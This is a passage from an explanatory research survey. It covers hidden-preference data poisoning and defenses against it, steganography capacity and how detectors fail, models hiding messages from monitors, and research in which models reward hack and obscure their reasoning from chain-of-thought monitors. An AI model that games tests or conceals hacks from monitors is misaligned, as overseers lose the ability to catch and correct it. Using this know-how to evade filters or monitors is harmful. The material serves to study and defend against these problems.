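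Subliminal learning had a serious weakness as a way of attacking other people's models. It worked when teacher and student started from the same model, but the effect almost disappeared when OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the data and Alibaba's Qwen learned from it.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) largely removed this weakness. Its data consisted of short answers to ordinary instructions, written by a teacher model with a hidden preference for one target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom). The researchers deleted every answer in which a keyword search or another language model found a trace of the target. They trained student models from several families and asked each one 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite religion". Students trained on clean data almost never named the target, but most of those trained on the filtered poisoned data often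 did.

Filters that stopped more obvious attacks hardly affected the one that planted hidden preferences. A language model judge caught every example of a standard backdoor that relied on a strange word. But even a judge given the target and an explanation of how the attack worked flagged at most 5.8% of the samples carrying hidden preferences. The basic version of the judge flagged 7.8% of clean data, so a rate of 5.8% is little evidence of an attack.

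Draganov and colleagues report that the attack survived 11 defenses applied to the data. This count needs some care, because one of the 11 was a control that deleted a random tenth of the samples. Others did reduce the effect. Having another model paraphrase every answer gave these results, compared with the control:

| Target | GPT-4.1, control | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 Mini, control | GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrased |
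|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

Paraphrasing cut the rate by more than half in four of the eight cases, though Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. The rate rose in one case, so paraphrasing is not a reliable defense. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison, which no real defender would have, eliminated the preference for Stalin in GPT-4.1 Mini but left the preference for the United Kingdom unchanged.

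### What the hidden preference costs the attacker

An attacker who can't test the victim's model beforehand will find it hard to predict the attack's strength. In three additional student models, the share of answers naming the target ranged from 6% to 96%. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time after training on one dataset, but named Catholicism only 12% of the time after training on the other. Gemma 4 showed the opposite pattern, naming Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%.

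The attacker also needs a large share of the data. In the main experiments, every sample came from the teacher with the hidden preference. When Draganov and colleagues diluted the poison, its effect depended on the percentage of poisoned samples, not their number. 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. If that held for a dataset of a million, the attacker would need 400,000 samples to keep the same 40% share, but they tested only the two smaller sizes.

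Backdoors with an overt trigger seem to need far less poisoned data than hidden preferences. Draganov and colleagues report that Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that a small, fixed number of poisoned samples was enough to compromise a language model, whatever share of the data they made up. An attacker could plant such a backdoor by adding a few samples to an enormous public collection, but would need to control much of a training set to plant a hidden preference. The two studies planted different behaviors, so comparing them doesn't isolate how much more poisoned data hiding requires. The comparison still suggests that an attacker must choose between a few conspicuous samples and many inconspicuous ones, as in the regression attacks.

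The kind of data also matters. Students trained with 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for the same number of answers to more restricted questions. A question with only one sensible answer leaves the teacher little room to express a preference, so poisoning a collection of arithmetic problems would probably achieve much less.

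Evading the monitor may limit the attacker most in what they can plant. In these experiments, they planted a sentiment, measured by which favorite the model named. That could matter in a model that advises millions of people, but it is very different from making a model write flawed code or leak passwords. Draganov and colleagues didn't test whether the method can affect the quality of a model's code. They also made a preference conditional, so that student models favored Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned Reagan. The reverse combination worked much worse.

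Hiding the sentiment may not have weakened the attack, though. Draganov and colleagues also produced data by altering the teacher's internal activity to induce the preference, and they left the open praise in. In most cases, students trained on those data named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time. Openly expressing a preference is therefore not always the best way to transmit it, and the researchers can't yet explain why.

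Once the student has learned a preference, it may be easy to find. When another model read the students' answers to direct questions about their preferences, it judged that something was wrong in every test of the ordinary pro-Reagan attack and in 30% of tests of a clean model. The conditional version was much harder to notice. An attacker can use it to hide the preference from both the filter and the audit, but the preference then doesn't affect most conversations.

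### Tracing the data or outvoting them

A filter could screen training data by their effect on the model rather than by their apparent subject. *Data attribution* estimates how much each piece of training data contributed to a particular behavior. In September 2026, Weckbecker and colleagues tested three such methods against the original form of subliminal learning, using three small language models and three animals for each.

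The best method worked fairly well on individual tokens. For a Qwen model with a hidden preference for dogs, training on only the 10% of tokens that the method ranked highest produced the full preference, and excluding the highest-ranked tokens sharply reduced it. When the preference was for elephants, the method separated the influential tokens much less clearly on the same model. The other two methods helped little.

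Removing whole samples was unreliable. In three of the nine combinations of model and animal, the best method ranked samples statistically no better than random. Weckbecker and colleagues suggest that the signal is in a few tokens scattered over many samples, so averaging over a sample loses some of it. That also explains why a filter that accepts or rejects whole samples is poorly suited to this kind of poison.

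Comparing the data with output from teachers with other preferences usually identified the responsible tokens better, but a defender will rarely have such teachers. Attribution has a similar limitation, because the defender must name the behavior to trace. A defender who suspects a secret preference for dogs can look for it, but can't search for whatever an attacker may have planted without knowing what it is.

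Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, avoid this problem by not trying to identify the poisoned data. They assume that a developer buys data for the same task from several suppliers. The developer trains a separate model on each supplier's data, writes new training answers using only what the models agree on, and trains a fresh model on those answers. The fresh model should learn the habits that every supplier taught without picking up a preference that only one of them planted.

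In one test of subliminal learning, two suppliers both taught the model to end its answers with a joke. One also planted a hidden preference for pandas, and the other a hidden preference for eagles. The final model added the joke to 86.17% of its answers, but its preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the original model's.

The same method also worked against openly harmful data. When three of four models had learned to give bad medical advice, the final model gave such advice in at most 5% of its answers, because the fourth model didn't support it. The final model kept the useful skill that all four had learned. But requiring unanimity means that a single supplier who leaves out something useful can remove it from the final model. Narang and colleagues therefore tried accepting anything that three of the four models supported. Under this rule, 36 of 80 medical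 answers were bad when three suppliers were harmful.

This defense makes the attack harder without inspecting the data. To plant a preference, the attacker has to control enough suppliers to create the necessary agreement, however well each sample is hidden. The method requires the developer to know which supplier provided which data, and an attacker who poses as several independent suppliers could defeat it. Narang and colleagues haven't tested it against suppliers who know the rule and adapt their data to it.

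## Steganography: how many bits can be sent unnoticed

The strength of a hidden preference depends on which questions researchers ask the student model. A hidden message, however, can be measured in bits, so we can calculate how much of it a sender gives up to avoid detection.

In the standard setting, a sender and a receiver exchange letters or pictures while a warden inspects everything. The warden is the monitor, and the hidden message is the payload. Encryption alone isn't enough, because an unreadable letter is suspicious. The sender succeeds only if the receiver can read the message and the warden can't tell it exists. Usually the sender and receiver share a secret key, and the warden may know their method but not the key.

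In 1998, Cachin proposed measuring security by KL divergence. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, state the definition as follows. Let C be the distribution of innocent covers and S the distribution of what the sender transmits. The system is ε-secure if

KL(C, S) < ε

and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. With perfect security, the transmissions have exactly the distribution of innocent covers, so neither statistics nor careful reading can do better than guessing. Here ε limits the divergence of the whole transmission, unlike the limit per time step in the control-system theorem. By the limit from the casino example, a divergence of 0.02 lets the warden's detection rate exceed the false positive rate by at most 10 percentage points.

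Cachin's definition assumes the best possible warden, and a poor one may hardly hinder the sender. Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, argue that the amount a sender can transmit depends on the detector as much as on the channel. In one of their examples, the warden flags any string of zeros and ones in which more than half the digits are ones. Of the 16 strings of length four, 11 pass, so the sender can convey 3.46 bits instead of 4, a loss of 14%. At a length of 1,000, the warden blocks almost half of all strings, but the sender loses less than one bit in 1,000.

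### The square root law

A sender often makes small changes to an existing cover, such as a photograph. Suppose a photograph has 10,000 pixels, and each independently has a 10% chance of being naturally odd, such as much brighter than its neighbors. The number of odd pixels then averages 1,000 and typically varies by about 30 from one photograph to the next. A sender who makes 30 more pixels odd, each carrying one bit, raises the expected count to 1,030, which is well within the normal range.

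Quadrupling the size of the photograph to 40,000 pixels raises the number of odd pixels to about 4,000, but only doubles the natural variation, to 60. The sender can therefore make only 60 changes at the same risk, so the message is twice as long but has half as many bits per pixel. The table shows how often a warden who counts odd pixels catches the sender, at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Pixels | Hidden bits | Bits per pixel | Natural variation | Caught |
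|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.0030 | 30 | 26% |
| 40,000 | 60 | 0.0015 | 60 | 26% |
| 40,000 | 120 | 0.0030 | 60 | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.0030 | 300 | almost always |

The general derivation starts with the share of elements that the sender changes, β. The KL divergence is zero when β is zero and can never be negative, so its curve is flat at that point. For small β, the divergence per element is therefore roughly aβ², where a depends on how conspicuous each change is. Over n independent elements, the total is

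naβ²

If the sender keeps this total at a fixed limit D, then β = √(D/an), and the number of changed elements is

nβ = √(Dn/a)

The message length is proportional to the number of changes, so it grows with the square root of the cover's length. The same calculation applies to the control-system attacker. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2021) derives this square-root law for images and other media by maximizing the hidden rate under a limit on KL divergence.

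Sending several photographs instead of one large one doesn't avoid the square root law, because a warden can combine the evidence from all of them. Under some versions of the law, the message can grow slightly faster, as √n × log n, because the choice of which elements to change can also carry information.

### What image detectors catch

In *Cover-Parameterised Multichannel Hybrid Steganography*, Omego and Bosy (2025) hid messages in 10,000 grayscale photographs of 512 by 512 pixels. They tested three detectors at three message lengths, measured in bits per pixel. The table shows how often each detector rated a photograph with a message as more suspicious than one without. Random guessing would give 50%.

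| Detector | 0.10 bits per pixel | 0.20 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRM+EC, which uses hand-designed statistics | 54% | 55% | 89% |
| Ye-Net, a neural network | 50% | 54% | 58% |
| Yedroudj-Net, a neural network | 50% | 57% | 93% |

At 0.10 bits per pixel, a photograph can hide about 26,000 bits, or 3,300 characters of text, and all three detectors did little better than guessing. At 0.40 bits per pixel, two of them did well but Ye-Net did not, so a test using only Ye-Net would have made even the longest messages seem fairly safe.

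A sender who is hard to detect in one photograph may still be detectable over many. SRM+EC's 54% is a weak signal, but a warden could average its scores over everything one sender posts. If the scores are independent and follow bell curves, averaging over 100 photographs would raise the 54% to about 87%. To compensate, the sender would have to hide less data in each photograph, as the square root law requires.

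Real detectors don't follow the law exactly. In *A Study on the Invariance in Security Whatever the Dimension of Images*, Planolles, Chaumont and Comby (2023) cropped photographs to different sizes while keeping their content statistically similar. They hid 0.4 bits per pixel in 256-by-256-pixel images. For images with four times as many pixels, the version of the law with the logarithm predicted that 0.225 bits per pixel would be equally hard to detect. At those rates, one detector was right 69% of the time on the small images and 62% on the larger ones, so the law had set the rate for the larger images too low.

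They then searched, at each image size, for the rate at which another detector was right 76% to 77% of the time. The rates were 0.40, 0.32 and 0.29 bits per pixel, with each size having four times as many pixels as the one before. The message therefore became 3.2 times as long after the first quadrupling and 3.6 times as long after the second, whereas the simple law allows only a doubling each time.

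Planolles and colleagues conclude that their images didn't meet some of the law's assumptions, such as independence between pixels. Another possible reason is that the law describes the best possible test, and a neural network may combine the evidence from a large image poorly. El-Arsh and colleagues found a similar gap. The rates they calculated as safe against the best possible detector were far below those of practical methods, which they attribute to real detectors falling short of that standard. A sender can exceed the law's limit while detectors are weak, but a warden who keeps the images can check them again with a better detector.

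### When the warden doesn't know what is normal

In the pixel example, the warden knew exactly how many odd pixels to expect. Suppose the natural share varies evenly between 9% and 11% from camera to camera, and the warden doesn't know which camera took the photograph. A sender who adds 0.3 percentage points shifts the range to 9.3% to 11.3%. Even with a photograph of unlimited size, the warden can be sure there is a hidden message only when the share is above 11%, which happens 15% of the time. The sender can therefore keep the rate constant as the photograph grows, so the length of the message grows in proportion to the size of the photograph.

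*Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) proved both results for messages hidden in the noise on a communication line, where the warden's line is noisier than the receiver's. When everyone knows the noise levels exactly, the length of the hidden message can grow only with the square root of the transmission's length. When the noise levels are fixed but known only to lie within certain ranges, it can grow in proportion to the transmission's length, if those ranges suit the sender.

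Knowing what normal behavior looks like therefore helps the warden as much as having more data. In the camera example, the square root law would apply again if the warden learned which camera the sender used.

### Sampling a cover that already contains the message

The law also doesn't limit a sender who knows the cover's distribution exactly and writes a new cover instead of altering an existing one. The sender uses the message to make choices that an innocent writer would make at random.

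Suppose that after "The weather was", an innocent writer puts "warm" half the time, "mild" a quarter of the time and "cool" a quarter of the time. The sender encrypts the message with the shared key, which makes its bits look like fair coin tosses. The sender then writes "warm" if the next bit is 0, "mild" if the next two bits are 10, and "cool" if they are 11. Because the bits are random, each word appears exactly as often as in innocent writing. The receiver, who knows the same probabilities and has the key, can recover the message from the words.

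Each such choice carries an average of 1.5 bits, which is its *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is. A thousand choices carry about 1,500 bits and 10,000 carry about 15,000, so the number of hidden bits per choice stays constant. The square root law doesn't apply because each word adds zero divergence.

Probabilities rarely divide so neatly. If "warm" has a probability of 60% and "mild" 40%, the sender can write "warm" for every 0, and for a 1 write "mild" 80% of the time and "warm" 20%. "Warm" then still appears 60% of the time. A receiver who sees "mild" knows that the bit was 1, while one who sees "warm" knows only that it was probably 0. Each word conveys about 0.61 bits on average.

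This rule is a *coupling*, a way of linking two random quantities that leaves the probabilities of each unchanged. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling between the encrypted bits and the cover. Perfect security doesn't make a method useful, because a sender who ignored the bits and chose words at random would also be perfectly secure. They also proved that, among these methods, the one with the lowest-entropy coupling conveys the most information, because knowing either the bits or the words then leaves the least uncertainty about the other.

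That coupling is too hard to compute exactly for large problems, but fast approximations come within one bit of it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues applied one word by word to text from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and also used it with models of speech and images. The divergence was about as small as a computer's rounding errors, many orders of magnitude smaller than with three earlier methods. Their method also generally sent more bits per step. The earlier methods had been well short of the best achievable trade-off, so the new method could improve on their stealth without shortening the message.

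The method has other drawbacks. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that the receiver sometimes gets bits wrong, and that the calculation is slow for a language model's full vocabulary. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) adds that the method can fall up to one bit short of the best coupling, which reduces capacity throughout the message. It also describes an alternative whose rate depends mainly on the probability of the most likely word. In the weather example, this alternative would limit the sender to about 1 bit per word instead of 1.5.

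A sender who has to start from an existing cover can also achieve a constant rate, provided that the changes leave its distribution intact. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* gives the capacity when the warden only watches and doesn't interfere:

capacity = maximum of H(X | S)

Here S is the original cover and X is the altered cover. H(X | S) is how uncertain someone who has the original would be about the altered cover. The maximum is taken over every way of altering the cover that preserves its distribution and stays within a limit on visible distortion. If the limit permits no changes, the capacity is zero.

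### Why language models come close to the exception

Sampling the cover was mostly theoretical for a long time, because nobody could state the probability of every possible sentence. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) says it is unrealistic to assume that these probabilities are known, but points out that language models now supply convincing ones. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which is what the sender in the weather example needed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 148 methods of hiding messages in text and found that the field has moved from rules of thumb to provable security.

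The proofs compare the sender's text with the model's own output, not with human writing. If the warden expects letters from a person, text that perfectly matches a language model's output may look suspicious for that reason alone. The assumption that innocent text comes from the model holds much better when a company monitors its own chatbot.

The entropy of a text limits how fast it can carry hidden bits. After "the United States of", the next word is almost certain, so it can carry almost no hidden information. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested hiding messages in data that ranged from sequences of 40 equally likely symbols, with 5.32 bits of entropy per symbol, to computer-generated speech, with 0.35 bits per step. A 20-character message, at 8 bits per character, would need at least 31 symbols or 458 steps of speech.

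Even perfectly secure steganography therefore reduces how much a sender can convey. If nobody were watching, a sender could choose freely among a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and convey 16.6 bits with each. If the text had to be as unpredictable as a choice among 40 equally likely tokens, each token could convey only 5.32 bits, a loss of 68%. The loss matters less when the message is ordinary prose, because predictable sentences compress to few bits. A hidden text can thus be as long as its cover, although equal length doesn't guarantee a low divergence.

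The sender and receiver also need a shared key, which they must agree on beforehand without the warden noticing. In the simplest scheme, the key is as long as the message. Their models must also match, because if the receiver's computer calculates slightly different probabilities for a word, the decoding can go wrong from that word onward. Yan and colleagues report a shift toward methods that don't require both sides to have the same model or full access to it.

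A security proof also covers only the mathematics, not the program that implements it. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent work has found statistical traces in implementations of methods that are secure in theory. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so the divergence is never exactly zero.

### Can models hide messages without outside tools?

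All of these schemes need a program that controls how each word is chosen. Normally a language model only supplies the probabilities, and separate software makes the random choice. A model hiding a message on its own has to do it through what it decides to write, while still giving the user a sensible answer.

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested 28 models on a simple version of this task. Each model had to answer an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, while hiding a sequence of digits in its answer by a prescribed rule, one digit per sentence. The monitor was another copy of the same model, which saw the question and answer and looked for hidden content. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model overall, and counts correct digits whether or not the monitor noticed anything.

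| Hidden digits | Whole sequence correct | Average share of numbers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54% | 92% |
| 8 | 54% | 78% |
| 16 | 0% | 29% |
| 26 | 0% | 19% |

A digit can carry at most 3.3 bits, so eight digits carry at most 27 bits in eight sentences. These sequences carried less because they rose in equal steps, such as 12, 15, 18, 21, and were easy to predict. An updated abstract of *NEST*, which covers 34 models, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hid sequences of eight single-digit numbers without any errors, so most of its failures at that length probably involved larger numbers.

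Accuracy rose with each generation of the Claude Opus family, from 43% to 45% to 55% averaged over all lengths. Some newer GPT models did worse than GPT-4.1, partly because they refused more often. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are not a lasting limit.

Tailor and colleagues tested longer messages with three smaller models. Each model hid a phrase of up to 20 characters in its answer to an ordinary request, following one of six encoding rules. A second copy of the model, which was given the rule, then tried to recover the phrase. Over 2,400 attempts per model, the receiver succeeded 89% of the time for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 59% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 53% for GPT-5.4 mini.

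These rates are much higher than Karpov's at comparable lengths, but they measure only whether the message arrived. Tailor and colleagues assessed detection separately, with a monitor that was given the request and the answer but not the rule. Many of the messages were poorly hidden. By the paper's figures, its original checks confirmed about 1,190 messages in GPT-5.4 mini's answers, and about 960 of those were encoded strings or scrambled words, which ordinary answers seldom contain. The models could also reason privately before answering, whereas Karpov turned such reasoning off where possible. A monitor with access to that reasoning would probably have detected the messages much more easily.

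The recovery rates may also overstate how many bits got through. When the researchers altered one character of the hidden phrase, Gemini 3.5 Flash returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases and the altered one in four. It seems to have guessed a familiar phrase from partial evidence. Such guessing helps with common English phrases, but it wouldn't work for a password, where no letter can be guessed from the others.

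The receiver's ability mattered as much as the sender's. From the same 158 answers, all with messages encoded the same way, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. A text can therefore contain a message even when transmission fails. In 168 of the 7,200 answers, the phrase was present but the receiver missed it.

Answer length was another limit. One rule needed long answers, and 337 of GPT-5.4 mini's 400 attempts were too short to hold the phrase.

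Models can hide messages better after training than when they are only prompted. *StegoBench* trained models to carry out 18 known schemes. Training worked when the scheme consisted of separate choices between individual words, with error rates as low as 0.2% to 1.7% of bits for one scheme. If errors are independent, a 160-bit message would arrive intact 73% of the time at the lower rate and 6% at the higher one. Schemes that required control over the structure of the text or its probability distribution were far less reliable, and larger models often did no better than smaller ones. A perfectly secure scheme requires control over the distribution, so the most secure methods seem to be among the hardest for a model to learn.

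This obstacle applies only to a model working alone. Tailor and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rippin and colleagues, which found that access to tools can help models use more sophisticated schemes. *Steganography in Large Language Models* reported in 2024 that hidden messages can also emerge indirectly from optimization pressure, without anyone asking for them.

### What paraphrasing removes

A warden who can't detect hidden messages can still try to destroy them. Harmsen and Pearlman's model includes an adversary who can alter whatever gets past the detector. With text, the warden can have a second language model paraphrase everything before it reaches the receiver.

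Suppose a sender can choose among eight ways of phrasing a sentence and four examples to illustrate it. The phrasing carries 3 bits and the example 2. A paraphraser that keeps the example but chooses the phrasing independently of the original removes the 3 bits in the phrasing and leaves the 2 in the example. Paraphrasing can therefore reduce the capacity to what the text's meaning can carry, but no further without changing that meaning.

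A weaker paraphraser leaves some of the original wording in place. If its changes flip each hidden bit independently with probability p, a standard result in information theory gives the share of the capacity that survives:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Flipping 11% of the bits halves the capacity, flipping 25% leaves 19% of it, and flipping half leaves none. These figures assume the sender spreads the message over a long text with enough repetition to correct the errors. A sender who expected no interference might lose the whole message to a few changed words. Tailor and colleagues mention work in which part of the information survived an alteration, though the receiver couldn't recover the complete message.

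Paraphrasing the training answers usually weakened the hidden preferences in the previous section without removing them, so the preferences behaved somewhat like information carried partly by a text's meaning.

Paraphrasing can also test whether a model's reasoning contains hidden steps that the model needs. If it does, rewording the reasoning should make the model's answers worse. Karpov cites a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues that paraphrased between 20% and 100% of a model's reasoning and found no sign of such steps. Karpov calls this weak evidence, and the model tested is now several generations old.

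A warden who paraphrases has to put every text, including the harmless ones, through a second pass of a language model, and the rewording can damage the text. Among the rewriting methods that Zheng and colleagues compared, the one that best preserved the meaning was by far the slowest, so limiting the damage can take much longer. The damage also depends on the kind of text. A travel recommendation can usually be reworded safely, but a contract may not be, because a lawyer may have chosen each word for its legal effect. In computer code, the paraphraser has some freedom to change names, comments and layout, but a careless change elsewhere can stop the program from working.

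## What happens when a model is trained against a monitor of its reasoning

In most of the steganography experiments, researchers asked or trained models to hide a message. A model's reasoning can also stop revealing what the model is doing as an unintended side effect of how developers reward the model.

Developers train reasoning models largely by *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error. The model attempts a task several times, each time writing out its reasoning and then an answer. A program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then makes the words in higher-scoring attempts more likely and those in lower-scoring attempts less likely. Over many tasks, the model learns to do whatever earns the most reward.

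The behavior that earns reward isn't always what the developer wanted. If the reward for writing a program depends on passing two tests, the model can write a program that recognizes those two inputs, returns the expected outputs and fails on everything else. Passing the tests without doing the task is an example of *reward hacking*. In this case, the payload is faulty work that the developer accepts as finished.

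### Why the reasoning gives hacks away

A hack in finished code can look like an honest mistake or an odd special case, but the model's reasoning often contains the plan. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much reading the reasoning helps a monitor, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied a frontier reasoning model during training on programming tasks that required it to write code that passed tests. The model discovered two hacks that worked across the training tasks, both of which bypassed the tests instead of solving the problem.

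The monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it checked. It caught 60% of these hacks when given only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when also given the model's reasoning. It could supervise a stronger model because that model's plans were written out in its reasoning.

### Putting the monitor's verdict into the reward

Baker and colleagues lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged the model's reasoning. A small amount of this training produced models that were more capable and hacked less, but with too much, the models learned to keep their intentions out of their reasoning while still hacking at a significant rate. OpenAI reported that the penalty did not stop most of the misbehavior.

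Both results can come from the same penalty, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hack always earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and a flag subtracts 1 point. A hack that the model plans openly then earns 0, an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average, and a hack that the reasoning doesn't reveal earns 1. If the model almost never produces unrevealed hacks at first, training moves it toward honest work. But when an unrevealed hack does appear by chance, it earns more than the average honest attempt, and training makes such hacks more common.

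Training a model against a monitor acts as an adaptive attack on the monitor, even if the model has no intention of deceiving anyone. The training procedure searches for reasoning that evades the monitor, as an optimizer searches for an adversarial example.

### Whether the hacking stops, weakens or goes out of sight

After a model is trained against a monitor of its reasoning, the monitor flags fewer hacking attempts. The model may have stopped hacking, it may be hacking as much as before without getting caught, or it may be hacking less and hiding the rest. Telling these apart requires a reliable measure of hacking that doesn't depend on the monitor.

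*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) includes such measures for three kinds of task. In the programming task, the reward depended only on two tests that the model could see, while a third, hidden test exposed programs written just to pass those two. In the mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In the third task, the model had to translate a theorem's statement, without proving it, into Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check. The reward depended only on whether the result was valid Lean. An empty statement could earn full reward, so a separate language model judged whether the translation was faithful.

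The main experiments trained Qwen models with 7 billion parameters. The monitor was another Qwen model of the same size, which read the task and the reasoning but not the answer.

| Task | Penalty for flagged reasoning | Hacks | Correct verdicts by the monitor | Genuine solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No | 96% | 92% | 3% |
| Programming | Yes | 72% | 28% | 25% |
| Mathematics | No | 99% | 32% | 0.6% |
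| Mathematics | Yes | 97% | 6% | 1.4% |
| Lean | No | 85% | 16% | 14% |
| Lean | Yes | 98% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

On programming, the penalty reduced hacks by a quarter, a stealth cost of 25%, and the model solved more problems honestly. But the monitor missed most of the remaining hacks. With the penalty, 72% of answers were hacks, and the monitor was wrong about 72% of all answers. At most 28% of answers could have been non-hacks that it wrongly flagged, so missed hacks made up at least 44%. Without the penalty, the monitor was wrong about fewer than 8% of answers, so missed hacks made up less than 8%. The penalty therefore reduced the total number of hacks but increased the number the monitor missed more than fivefold.

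Training went the same way as in the invented example. Hacking on the programming task declined for about 400 steps, then returned once the model's reasoning no longer revealed it.

On mathematics, the hacking continued at almost full strength, with a stealth cost of about 2%. On Lean, the penalty increased hacking. About 99% of the translations earned the reward with or without the penalty, but with it, hacks replaced nearly all the genuine translations. In a second model, Google's Gemma, hacks also rose, from 83% to 98%.

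Sometimes the hacking does stop. Anwar and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with a Llama model as the monitor and told the monitor exactly which flaw in the grader to look for. In two of three training runs, hacking stayed low and the trained model solved about as many problems as one trained with a correct grader. In the third run, with the same settings, nearly all the answers were hacks and the monitor missed them. A developer who did only one run could have concluded either that the penalty works or that it fails completely.

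Models can still learn to hack when the monitor penalizing them doesn't read their reasoning. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model that wrote no reasoning before its answers. Their monitors read either the answers or the model's internal activity. On programming problems, most of the penalized models still learned to hack. Once the researchers closed the loophole that allowed hacking, these models solved far fewer problems than a model that had never had the chance to hack. Those trained against the monitor that read internal activity did slightly worse than before any training.

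Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors whose mistakes were random. A simulated monitor that was right 90% or even 70% of the time did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training, because the model can't learn to exploit random mistakes. With the 90% monitor, a hack earned an average reward of 0.8 however the model carried it out, while an attempt to solve the problem earned about 1.25. Real monitors make systematic mistakes, which the model learns to exploit during training, so their accuracy before training is a poor guide to how much hacking they will prevent.

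### Penalties on answers can change the reasoning too

Baker and colleagues' results suggested a compromise in which the developer penalizes bad answers but never bases the reward on the reasoning. In November 2025, Drori, Marks and colleagues reported in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that this doesn't fully protect the reasoning. When they trained models against monitors that were given only the output, the reasoning still became less revealing.

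They identified two reasons why training a model to write harmless-looking answers can also make its reasoning look harmless. The first is that the same model writes both, so it may apply the habit it learns for answers to its reasoning. The second is that harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely. Attempts with such reasoning therefore tend to score well, and training reinforces the whole attempt, including the reasoning.

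Each cause suggests a remedy. A developer can have separate models write the reasoning and the answer, or apply the penalty for a bad answer only to the words of the answer. Drori and colleagues found that these changes gave a better tradeoff between readable reasoning and task performance than ordinary training. Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues later found that obfuscation learned from penalties on answers can carry over to tasks outside the training.

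A flawed reward can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor even without any penalty. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, on rewards that contradicted the instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. In another, the model compared two responses that people liked equally, but was rewarded for preferring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude. The third rewarded programs that passed only some of the tests.

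The models hacked in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on correct rewards. A monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the first task, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the word limit, even though the answers could be three times too long. A more capable monitor did only slightly better overall. On the comparison task, it caught no more hacks than the first monitor, because the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

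The models reasoned about what the prompt asked for and learned separately to do what the reward favored, so it would be a stretch to call this hiding. Exceeding a word limit takes no planning, so a model can do it without reasoning about it. This doesn't settle whether a model can do a hard task without readable reasoning. The mathematics results in the table probably have a similar explanation, since giving a negative number is easy, and the monitor was right only 32% of the time even without a penalty.

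Training on answers doesn't always have this effect. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested earlier reports that reasoning becomes more informative early in training with checkable rewards. They found that it can, but the improvement depends strongly on the training data.

Yan and Hewitt made the hacking visible again. They showed a language model examples of high- and low-scoring answers, asked it to describe what the reward seemed to favor, and trained a fresh model with that description in half of its prompts. The monitor then caught 85% of hacks instead of 18%. Hacking declined only from 87% to 79%, but a developer who can see a hack can fix the reward. The monitor also raised more false alarms, particularly on the comparison task, where it began to flag the reasoning of models trained on the correct reward.

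### A reward for informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues tried to prevent obfuscation by rewarding reasoning that helps predict the answer. Their reward is based on *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here, it is the average KL divergence between predictions of the answer made after reading the reasoning and predictions made from the task alone.

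They first proved a limit on any monitor of reasoning. Let I be the mutual information between the reasoning and the fact the monitor wants to know, such as whether the answer is a hack. Then reading the reasoning can improve the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most

√(2I)

If I is 0.02, the improvement from reading the reasoning is at most 20 percentage points for any monitor, and if I is zero, there is no improvement. This limit comes from the same inequality that bounds the casino's test for loaded coins.

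A developer usually can't reward I directly, because that requires knowing which answers are hacks. The added reward uses the whole answer instead. During training, the model makes 16 attempts at each task, and the score for an attempt is

log P(answer, given its own reasoning) − log (average of P(answer, given each of the 16 pieces of reasoning))

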